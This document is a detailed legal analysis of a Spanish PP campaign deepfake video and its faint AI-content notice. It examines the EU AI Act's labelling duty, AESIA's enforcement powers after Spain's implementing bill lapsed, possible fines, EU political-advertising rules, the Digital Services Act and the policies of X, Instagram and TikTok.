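The notice read "Contenido generado con IA" (content generated with AI), according to Token Runner, which measured it on the PP's own copy of the video. It was in semi-transparent letters at the bottom centre of a vertical picture 768 pixels wide and 1,344 high. The line of text took up about 1.6% of the picture's height and the capital letters about 1.1%, or roughly 15 pixels. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, also described the type as tiny and nearly transparent.

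On a phone that shows the video 12 centimetres tall, the capitals would be about 1.3 millimetres high. That is little more than half the height of capitals in ordinary newspaper text, which is printed in solid black on a still page.

The notice disappeared at 46.5 seconds, when the closing card came up. Token Runner mentions no other gap, so the notice was apparently on screen throughout the confessions. The card probably showed only a slogan or party logo, in which case the notice's absence from it matters little.

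The notice's position may have made it harder to see. TikTok and Instagram place the account name and caption over the lower part of vertical videos, so this text could have covered some or all of the notice.

### What does a clear label look like?

Under the European Commission's interpretation, a disclosure is clear if people notice it and easily understand it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from what surrounds it. A disclosure fails if people can easily miss it under normal viewing conditions, which for this video mostly meant scrolling on a phone.

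The code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, gives more practical detail. Signing is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission. Deployers who sign can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply with the Act. Those who do not sign must show that their own method is adequate, and the guidelines suggest comparing it with the code. There is no evidence that the PP signed, but the code is still the obvious standard of comparison.

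Signatories to the code agree to place labels where people will notice them immediately under normal conditions, and to embed them in the content where possible, according to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The label must be recognisable and proportionate in size, according to the law firm Philip Lee. For video, DLA Piper gives a top corner as an example of a suitable place. Long or live videos should repeat the label for people who join late or see only a clip.

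The EU has designed free icons for labelling AI content, built around the capital letters "AI". Two of the three versions add the word "generated" or "modified". Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that labels with clear text worked better in user tests than icons alone. The icons are optional. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, deployers must label the content but may choose another clear and recognisable label.

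The PP got some of this right. Its wording was plain, complete and in the audience's language, and arguably more informative than a bare icon. The notice was part of the picture, so it would remain in downloaded copies. It also stayed on screen during all six confessions, which is better than a large label that disappears after three seconds. Anyone who extracted the Gómez clip would have copied the notice too, unless they cropped the bottom of the frame. But messaging apps compress videos, which could easily make the notice's translucent, 15-pixel-high letters illegible.

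The notice was too small, too transparent and poorly placed, and the PP could have fixed all three problems in minutes. The same words in solid white on a dark strip near the top, at three or four times the size, would very probably have been enough.

### If the video was an ordinary deepfake

This notice does not meet the full standard for labelling an ordinary deepfake. A first-time viewer who is watching a face and reading a caption can easily miss faint, millimetre-high letters at the edge of the screen. Journalists found the notice, but they were examining the video closely, and the Act is meant to protect people who watch less carefully.

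The Act sets no minimum size for a disclosure, as the PP could object, so borderline cases will be difficult. This case isn't borderline, because the type was both very small and partly transparent. The only practical reason to make a disclosure transparent is to make it less noticeable.

The European Commission allows deployers to use the labelling tools that large platforms offer, as long as the resulting label is clear and distinguishable. The PP might therefore have complied on TikTok or Instagram by switching on the platform's AI label, even if the notice in the video itself was useless. The reports on the video do not mention any such label.

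People who are blind, or who listened without looking at the screen, heard what sounded like Gómez confessing, without any warning. The Act does not specifically require a spoken notice on a video, and audible disclosure is optional under the code, as Munch notes. But a short spoken notice would have been useful because the video depended so heavily on cloned voices.

### If it was evidently satire

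The PP's satire defence does not remove the need for some disclosure under article 50. Anyone who deploys a deepfake in an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work must still disclose it, but may do so in any "appropriate" way that does not spoil the work for its audience.

The video fits the European Commission's description of satire, which covers works that criticise politics or public figures through irony, mockery and similar techniques. One of the Commission's examples is an altered image that puts a real politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies.

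It is less certain that the video was *evidently* satirical. The Commission wants this word read strictly, so content whose nature might be unclear to the audience does not qualify for the lighter duty. Relevant factors include the style, the place of publication and what the audience expects.

The video's style helps the PP's case, since six people repeat the same absurd refrain on a set that mimics Sánchez's. Posting it on the party's official account doesn't help, because people go there for the party's real positions and speeches. But the PP had posted several AI images of Sánchez in the previous week, so its regular followers had some warning.

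Judge De Torres's refusal of the criminal complaint also helps the PP a little, but she was deciding whether anyone might have committed a crime. She could recognise political criticism in the video without deciding that its nature was evident to everyone who saw it.

The Commission adds that the full duty applies if a deepfake is both informative and creative. The PP was joking, but it also wanted voters to believe that Gómez owed her post to her husband. Nearly every satirist wants the audience to believe something, so if this condition were read broadly, almost no political content would qualify for the lighter duty. That would contradict the Commission's own example of the mocked politician. The condition makes more sense for deepfakes presented as news or documentary, which this video was not.

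Seen in full, the video was therefore probably evident satire. If so, the PP has a reasonable argument that its notice was enough. According to DLA Piper, the code allows makers of satirical and artistic works to disclose a deepfake in the end credits or in exhibition notes. A faint notice that stays on screen for 46 seconds seems to give viewers more warning than a line in the credits.

The comparison with film credits is weaker than it looks. People in a cinema know they are watching a film and can read the credits if they stay, but people on TikTok often swipe away before a video ends. The PP also left the notice off the video's closing card, which was its closest equivalent to end credits.

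The European Commission also says that satirical deepfakes must comply with paragraph 5, which requires a clear and distinguishable disclosure. Satirists have more freedom over the form and timing of the label, but people must still be able to read it. That freedom is meant to protect the work, and a legible line of text would not have hampered anyone's enjoyment of this video.

The notice therefore probably fails on this reading too, though this is less certain. A lenient regulator could decide that the right words, shown throughout the confessions, were "appropriate" for an obvious parody, while a strict one could decide that the notice doesn't count as disclosure because most people don't see it.

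Even a label that fully complied with the Act would not have ended the PP's legal problems. The Commission states that deployers under the lighter labelling duty must still respect data protection law and people's rights over their image and voice.

### If it was too obvious to deceive

A fake that would not look authentic to anyone in the foreseeable audience is not a deepfake under the Act, so it needs no label. On this reading, the PP did more than the law required by including a notice, and the size of the notice's type is irrelevant.

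The European Commission's examples of such content are much stranger than the PP's video. They include a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower and mice arguing about cheese. The PP's clip of Sánchez pointing a gun at a zombie version of his former minister is closer to these examples. In the confession video, only the words are hard to believe, and a viewer has to know something about the people in it to realise they would never say such things.

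The PP could still appeal to context, because the Commission accepts that realistic content may fall outside the definition of a deepfake if the audience does not expect it to be authentic, as with special effects in a film. A court could also reject the Commission's concern for the least experienced viewers and ask what an ordinary voter would think, since the Act refers only to "a person".

The main difficulty with this argument is that the Act has a special rule for deepfakes in *evidently* satirical works, and that rule still requires disclosure. If an obvious joke were never a deepfake, the rule would have very little to apply to. Its drafters must have thought that people can recognise a work as a joke and still be unsure whether a face or voice in it is real.

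French criminal law gives more weight to whether a fake is obvious. According to DLA Piper, it punishes people who share AI-made images or words of an identifiable person without consent, but only if the artificial origin is neither evident nor expressly disclosed. A French court that found the video obviously fake would not need to examine the notice. Under the AI Act, the PP would have the much harder task of showing that the video was obviously fake to nearly everyone.

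### What lawyers have said about the video

The published legal opinions favour the PP more than this reading of article 50 does. According to Token Runner, the lawyers El País consulted agreed that the protections for free speech and satire are broad enough to cover the video, though the newspaper stopped short of calling it "not illegal".

These opinions are about whether the PP could publish the video. The lawyers may well be right about that even if the notice falls short of the AI Act. Article 50 requires a label that people can see, and the lawyers' reported remarks do not deal with the notice's size or transparency.

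The Central Electoral Board's finding that the PP had respected transparency doesn't settle whether the video's notice met the AI Act either. The board was presumably applying the electoral law, which has no standard for labelling AI content. Token Runner wrote on 28 October that no regulator or court had ruled on whether the video was lawful. Judge De Torres has since found no crime in it, but under the AI Act a bad label is an administrative breach, not a crime, and a regulator would have to pursue it.

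## Who in Spain could enforce the labelling rule?

The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) had the best claim to enforce article 50 in October 2026, but it almost certainly could not have fined the PP. Although the party had a legal duty to label its deepfake, Spain needed its own law to set the penalties for breaching that duty. The bill that contained them lapsed when parliament was dissolved, fifteen days before the PP posted the video.

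### AESIA's claim

The AI Act leaves most enforcement to national "market surveillance authorities". Each EU country had to name at least one and set its penalties by 2 August 2025.

The Spanish government set up AESIA in 2023, before the Act existed. The aim was to prepare for the duties that the EU would impose, according to the founding decree in the official gazette (BOE, 2023). AESIA now calls itself a market surveillance authority in a document on its legal framework, and it publishes advice on article 50. In a leaflet, it advises citizens to look for a visible label or icon on images and video, and urges them to demand their digital rights.

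No other Spanish body had a comparable claim to enforce the labelling rule. The data protection agency enforces the GDPR and the Central Electoral Board enforces the electoral law, and neither law has a rule on labelling AI content.

AESIA had weaker authority to enforce article 50 than it suggested in its leaflets, because parliament never passed the law that would have expressly put it in charge.

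### From the 2025 draft to the 2026 bill

The government approved a first draft of that law in March 2025 and chose an urgent procedure, esmartcity.es (2025) reported. Under the draft, the Central Electoral Board would have supervised AI systems that affect democratic processes. The government announced fines of 500,000 to 7.5 million euros for serious offences, including failure to label a deepfake. The maximum of 35 million euros that Reuters reported is for AI practices that the EU bans.

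The urgent procedure took more than fourteen months. The cabinet sent the bill to parliament on 26 May 2026, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026), the digital ministry. The Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), the bill's text as published by the lower house on 12 June, gives AESIA the supervision of AI systems for influencing elections. The government's slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), call AESIA the "árbitro" (referee) and list five other authorities, but not the electoral board. The bill, which later lapsed, would therefore have given the board no part in supervising AI, although the 2025 draft did.

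This change probably made no difference to the video. The election clause concerned "high-risk" systems, meaning tools intended to sway voters, such as software that picks a message for each person. A general video generator does not become high-risk just because a party uses it to make a campaign clip.

Article 5 of the bill made AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, responsible for every system subject to article 50 of the AI Act, which contains the labelling rule. The bill made the data protection agency responsible for biometrics, migration and some banned practices, but not labelling.

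The bill kept unlabelled deepfakes among the serious offences for deployers. The maximum fine was still 7.5 million euros or, for a company, 1% of worldwide turnover if that was higher. The bill dropped the minimum fine of half a million euros, so AESIA could have imposed a token fine for a small mistake.

Parliament had the bill for about four months, including the summer. The lower house sent it to the economy committee on 8 June, with amendments due by 30 June. The cabinet approved the dissolution of parliament on 5 October, and the bill lapsed when the decree took effect the next day, according to González Senosiain (2026), in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*. Euronews' *El otro 29N* (2026) and laSexta's *Las leyes del Gobierno que decaen por el adelanto electoral* (2026) reported that many other bills also lapsed.

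Sánchez bears some of the responsibility. On 1 October he called for government supervision of technology companies, comparing self-regulation to putting the fox in charge of the henhouse. Four days later he called the election that ended his own supervision bill. González Senosiain noted that Sánchez spoke for more than nine minutes that day and spent about five seconds on AI.

But Spain had already missed the EU's deadline by fourteen months when parliament was dissolved. Other countries had problems too. A 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act listed delays in designating authorities among the obstacles to applying the law.

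### Could AESIA have fined the PP without the bill?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) claimed that AESIA had held full power to impose fines of up to 35 million euros since August 2025, probably because the AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply that month.

However, article 99 of the Act requires member states to lay down the rules on penalties and does not itself give any agency the power to fine. The preamble of the Spanish bill states that only a law can define offences, grade penalties and assign the power to punish, so the government probably did not think AESIA could already fine people. AESIA's founding decree is not a law passed by parliament. The constitution also bans punishing conduct that was not an offence when it took place.

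A lawyer for AESIA could reply that an EU regulation is itself legislation in force. Article 50 defines the duty, article 99 gives the maximum fine, and the PP could have read both before it posted the video. This is a serious argument that the PP had fair warning, but it leaves too much unsettled, because nobody had fixed how grave the offence was, how long AESIA had to pursue it or what procedure it should follow.

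The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar gap in 2004, in a case about counterfeit watches passing through Austria. An EU regulation prohibited the trade and left the penalties to member states. The court held that Austria could not impose criminal penalties if its own law did not punish the conduct, even though that law fell short of what the EU required. Spain applies the same principle to administrative fines, which are the kind AESIA would impose.

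The government could have tried to apply the AI Act through a decree-law before August 2026, which would have been faster than passing a bill. A decree-law has the force of a statute at once, although the lower house must ratify it within thirty days. The cabinet issued one in July 2018, when the GDPR had taken effect but Spain had not yet adapted its law, to settle who was liable and how the data protection agency should proceed. The government might well have lost a ratification vote on the AI Act, since the PP, Vox and the Catalan party Junts defeated two decrees on rented housing three days before Sánchez called the election.

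A decree-law issued after 21 October would have come too late to cover the video.

### What the PP still had to do

An EU regulation binds people and organisations without any national law, so the PP had to label its deepfakes whatever happened to the bill.

Article 85 of the AI Act also lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to the market surveillance authority. Any voter who found the notice illegible could therefore have complained to AESIA, even if the deepfake didn't depict them. The bill would have added a single window for complaints and given AESIA ten working days to forward each one to the right authority.

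AESIA could have asked the PP to enlarge the notice, or said publicly that it fell short of article 50. The PP could have ignored either step without being fined, but a public statement in October would at least have given the other parties a standard to follow for the rest of the campaign.

The breach could also matter in a civil court. If Gómez sues over the use of her image, she can argue that the PP copied her closely and didn't tell viewers clearly that they were watching a deepfake. Article 50 doesn't itself entitle her to compensation, but a judge could take the poor label into account.

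The European Commission could not have stepped in for AESIA, because it has no power to fine a Spanish party for a badly labelled video. It can take Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to set penalties, but the case would last years and put pressure on the government, not the PP.

If a new parliament passes the penalties, AESIA might argue that a video still online is a continuing breach, since new viewers keep seeing it. The PP would answer that any breach occurred when it published the post, before the penalties existed. It could avoid the dispute by replacing the notice or deleting the video.

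### How large could a fine have been?

The AI Act's maximum fine for a breach of article 50 is 15 million euros or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, according to Compliance Kit's *Transparency Obligations under Art. 50 EU AI Act*. The Spanish bill set these limits at 7.5 million euros and 1%. Its limits for labelling breaches therefore don't match article 99, although its preamble claims that its limits do. The government could argue that "up to" allows a country to set a lower maximum. The Commission could reply that the EU wanted the full range to be available for serious cases.

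Political parties have no exemption. The Act lets each country decide how far to fine public authorities, and the bill would have given public bodies and constitutional institutions a formal warning and orders to correct the problem instead of a fine. The PP is neither, since Spanish law treats parties as private associations even though the Constitution gives them a public role. Parliament could have modelled an exemption on Spain's data protection law, which protects parliamentary groups from fines but not the parties behind them.

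Under the bill, a party could have faced a lower maximum fine if it counted as a small or medium-sized company. Such companies could benefit from whichever limit was lower, the fixed sum or the percentage, so a party with an annual income of 40 million euros would have faced a maximum of 400,000 euros instead of 7.5 million. The higher figure would probably have applied, because a company must carry out an economic activity and campaigning is not one. But a party's lawyers would surely have argued that its paid events and merchandise counted as economic activity.

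In practice, the fine would have been far below either limit. The AI Act and the bill list similar factors for setting the amount:

- the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the harm they suffered;
- whether the offender acted deliberately or carelessly;
- its size, and any money it gained or saved;
- earlier fines for the same conduct;
- its cooperation with the authorities and its efforts to limit the harm.

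The audience of about two million and the PP's failure to enlarge the notice after people complained both count against the party. In its favour, the party included a notice, kept it on screen during the confessions and made no obvious profit. AESIA would also have had to respect free expression. A fine in the tens of thousands of euros seems more realistic than one in the millions. The bill also offered discounts of up to 50% to offenders who admitted responsibility and paid early.

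The fine would almost certainly have come after the vote. The bill gave the authority eighteen months to decide a serious case, and required it to pause if the facts might also amount to a crime. Gómez's criminal complaint could therefore have delayed AESIA until the judge refused the complaint in December.

Interim orders would have helped viewers more than any later fine. In urgent cases, the bill allowed them for up to three months, even before formal proceedings began. Most of its examples concern dangerous AI systems, such as switching one off or warning its users, but it allowed other measures too. AESIA might have ordered the PP to put a readable label on the video within days.

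### The problem of AESIA's independence

AESIA is a state agency that belongs to the digital ministry, the finance ministry confirms. The digital minister, Óscar López, had called the video "a colossal lie". If AESIA had acted against the PP in October, the party would have accused López of using a regulator against the opposition weeks before an election. Many voters would have believed the accusation, even if the agency's staff had received no instructions and applied the law correctly.

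The bill only partly addressed this. It gave the government six months to propose new rules for AESIA, including fixed terms for its directors, limited grounds for dismissing them and freedom from outside instructions. The clause on election systems would not have taken effect until those rules did. The AI Act requires special independence for supervising such systems.

The labelling power, by contrast, would have applied from the day after the law's publication, while AESIA still belonged to the ministry. If parliament had passed the bill in September, the agency could have opened a case against the main opposition party in the middle of the campaign.

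This is a good reason to have the electoral board enforce the rule for campaign material. The 2025 draft probably did not give it that power, because the draft concerned AI systems rather than labels on individual videos. But the board is independent of the government, already decides cases quickly during elections and could borrow AESIA's technical staff. Its members sometimes split along political lines, but they would have little to disagree about when judging whether people can read a label on a phone.

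### Did any authority act on the video?

By 5 December, there was no publicly known complaint to AESIA about the video, and no known case or public statement by the agency. Someone may still have complained, because regulators often examine complaints without announcing them and a private citizen's letter would not necessarily reach the newspapers. Complaints to the data protection agency may also have gone unreported.

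It is also unclear whether the electoral board or Judge De Torres considered the AI Act. The short passages that the press quoted from their decisions do not mention it, but the full texts may.

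## Did EU rules on political advertising and online platforms add any duty?

EU rules on political advertising and online platforms probably added no duty for the PP. The political advertising regulation requires a notice when somebody pays for a political message, and the PP apparently posted its video without paying. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, applies to X, Instagram and TikTok, which all carried the video. It requires those companies to reduce risks to elections across their services, but it doesn't require them to remove a lawful video. TikTok's own rules came closer to forbidding the video than either law did.

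### Was the video a political advertisement?

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the advertising rules and has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission. Article 3 defines political advertising as preparing, publishing or spreading a message "by any means", whether normally for payment, through "in-house activities" or as part of an advertising campaign. The message must come from a political actor, such as a party, or be "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. Purely private or commercial messages from political actors don't count.

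The PP's video easily meets this definition, even if the party made it in-house and paid nobody to spread it.

This makes little practical difference, because the duties to label ads and keep records apply only to advertising services, which are normally provided for payment. The European Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that these duties do not cover a user's post if the platform is not paid to spread it, unless somebody else has paid the user to post, as with an influencer. In *EU Regulation on Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a guide for civil society groups, Calabrese (2026) also treats unpaid posts as unaffected.

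This limit exists partly because the EU based the labelling rules on its power over the single market, which covers trade in services but not the conduct of national campaigns. A broader rule would also have imposed paperwork on every local candidate who posted from a phone.

But Meta and Google have withdrawn from the EU's political ad market, which removed about 87 million euros in annual spending, according to the news site Pulse Z, and much of the activity has shifted to unpaid posts and influencers. The labelling rules therefore do not cover a large part of modern campaigning, including videos like the PP's.

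### Does a recommendation feed count as ad delivery?

One part of the regulation does apply to in-house work. It restricts targeting and "ad-delivery techniques", which use personal data to increase an ad's reach or visibility. TikTok's feed uses personal data to choose videos for each user, so a lawyer could argue that TikTok used such a technique when it recommended the PP's post.

Calabrese's narrower reading, that an organisation posting on a platform triggers these rules only when it pays for promotion, is more plausible. These techniques are lawful only if the people whose data the platform uses have explicitly consented to that use for political advertising. Since the definition of political advertising includes unpaid party posts, the broader reading would stop platforms from using personal data to recommend any party's posts without that consent.

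### Did the PP pay anyone?

If the PP hired an agency to make the video, part of the regulation would apply. The European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), a consultation draft, gives the example of a contractor who makes short videos for a party's own social media accounts. The contractor is providing a paid service even though the party posts the videos itself.

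Such an agency would have had to record what it charged, where the money came from and who commissioned the work, and keep the records for seven years. The Socialists or a journalist could have requested this information for free, and the agency would have had up to a month to answer. The records would have shown the cost of the video, but not necessarily who approved the script.

Even then, probably nobody would have had to show viewers a notice. That duty falls on the "publisher", meaning someone who publishes or spreads political ads as a paid service, and the PP posted the video for itself.

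If the PP had paid a platform to promote the video, the platform would have been a publisher. The PP, as the "sponsor", would have had to declare truthfully that the ad was political and supply most of the details for the notice.

The PP probably did not pay to promote the video, though this is unclear. TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, do not accept political ads in the EU, according to Calabrese. Pulse Z describes X's policy as vague, so X was the most plausible place to buy promotion. The video's audience was also typical for the PP that month. Spanish law bans paid advertising before the campaign, so the Socialists had good reason to tell the Central Electoral Board about any payment they knew of, but the press reports of its ruling mention none.

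X's public archive of ads may not settle the question. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep each ad in a searchable archive, with the name of whoever paid for it, until a year after it was last shown. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly because of defects in its archive. Unless X has fixed them, finding no ad there would be only weak evidence that none ran.

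### What would the notice have said?

Articles 11 and 12 require the publisher to provide a prominent label and a longer transparency notice, which between them must state:

- that the message is a political advertisement;
- who the sponsor is and who ultimately controls it;
- which election the ad concerns;
- how much the providers received and where the money came from;
- whether anyone used targeting or ad-delivery techniques.

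None of this shows viewers whether the content is synthetic. The additional disclosures on targeting cover AI only when it is used to choose who sees an ad. A platform could therefore display a complete and accurate notice beside a deepfake that viewers take for real. Only the AI Act's separate labelling duty addresses this.

The regulation also does not require political ads to be true, and it does not govern what buyers make Begoña Gómez say in them. The Commission calls it a system of "truthful self-declaration" by buyers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU guidelines on political-ads regulation*. Buyers have to tell the truth about themselves and their money.

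A label could still have helped some viewers, because it has to stay in place when other people share the ad. Somebody who received only the few seconds with Gómez might have seen that the clip came from the PP, which is a good reason to doubt a confession by the Socialist prime minister's wife.

### What does the Digital Services Act require?

The DSA has extra rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated X, Instagram and TikTok as "very large" platforms in 2023.

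Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks to elections and civic debate. Under article 35, they must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. The article lists possible measures, including marking realistic deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to identify such content, but a company can choose others if they work.

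The Commission published guidelines on election risks in March 2024. They advise platforms to:

- set up teams that know the country and its languages;
- contact national authorities before the vote;
- label realistic AI-made content clearly;
- prepare a fast response to incidents;
- review afterwards how well the measures worked.

The guidelines are not binding, but a company that ignores them should be able to show that its own measures are equally effective.

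A prominent platform label would have made up for the PP's faint notice. But the duty to manage election risks falls on the platforms, so the PP could not have breached it.

### Managing a risk or removing a video

A platform can comply with article 35 without removing the PP's video. Deleting the video doesn't guarantee compliance either. For instance, a platform can be in breach if a moderator happens to notice this deepfake but the company has no working method for finding or labelling others.

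Two European Commission cases concern how a company runs its service, not whether it should have removed a particular post. In December 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election. It also opened a case against X over sexual deepfakes and other content from Grok, X's chatbot, according to a headline in El Plural.

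A platform's duty to remove content normally depends on whether another law makes it illegal. Anyone can notify a platform of material they consider illegal, and the platform must examine the notice promptly and carefully. A platform that knows material is illegal and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. Courts and authorities with the necessary powers under national law can also order removal.

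No court or authority appears to have ordered the platforms to remove the PP's video. The National Court turned Leire Díez away, the electoral board found no breach and Judge De Torres found no crime. Gómez could have told the platforms that the video infringed her right to her own image, but their moderators would then have had to weigh that right against political satire. That is a difficult question, and no Spanish court had decided it for this video.

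The PP's poor label did not make the video illegal content either. The preamble to the AI Act states that the Act's labelling duty should not influence a platform's decision on whether specific content is illegal. This is sensible, because making an unreadable label readable is a much milder remedy than deleting a party's lawful speech.

Platforms also had no general duty to look for such videos. The DSA forbids governments from imposing general monitoring on them, and the advertising regulation creates no such duty for political content.

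### Who could have put pressure on the platforms?

Only the Commission can enforce the risk duties of very large platforms. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but an investigation usually takes much longer than an election campaign.

Spain's digital services coordinator is the competition and markets regulator, the CNMC. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take Spain to the EU's Court of Justice for not giving the CNMC the powers it needed for the role. Even with those powers, the CNMC could not have ruled on whether X had managed election risks properly.

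It could still have prepared for the election with the platforms. Before Germany's election in February 2025, the German coordinator met the large platforms and tested how they would respond to invented incidents. A similar exercise in Spain could have established whom to call about a misleading deepfake and how quickly a platform would label it.

### What did X, Instagram and TikTok do?

Platforms can forbid content that the law allows. TikTok's 2024 guidelines prohibited misleading AI-made content that falsely shows a public figure engaging in criminal behaviour or taking a position on a political issue. They also prohibited using the likeness of a private person without permission, so Gómez could argue that the deepfake broke the rules whether TikTok considered her a public figure or a private person.

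If those rules still applied in October 2026, TikTok had good grounds to act. In the video, Díez's likeness admits to hiring thugs, and the six likenesses call themselves lefties. The PP would have replied that an obvious parody isn't misleading.

Meta's policy was milder. In 2024 it stopped removing videos just because they had been manipulated, and began to rely more on labels. It told users to disclose realistic AI-made video and sound, and said it could add a more prominent label when there was an especially high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter. Under these rules, the most likely outcome for the deepfake on Instagram was a label.

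X's policy prohibited synthetic media that could deceive people and cause harm, but exempted satire that did not cause significant confusion about its authenticity. The PP could easily have relied on that exemption. X also lets volunteers write notes that appear under misleading posts once enough users with differing views rate them as helpful.

It is not publicly known whether any of the three platforms labelled or restricted the video. It was still on X after a week, when Token Runner counted its views there on 28 October. Instagram and TikTok also seem unlikely to have removed it. The DSA requires platforms to tell an author why they restricted a post, and the PP would probably have complained loudly about censorship during a campaign. A small AI label would have attracted much less attention, so a platform may have added one without any newspaper mentioning it.

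It is also unclear whether the Socialists, the government or the CNMC asked the platforms to act. The known complaints were about the PP, but anyone can report a post through an app without announcing it.

Asking for a clearer label would have been more useful than asking for removal, because a platform could have added a label within hours without deciding whether the video was lawful satire. The request would have been safer coming from the people depicted or the Socialist party than from the government, because a minister asking X to delete an opposition video would have given the PP much stronger grounds for complaint than a label would.
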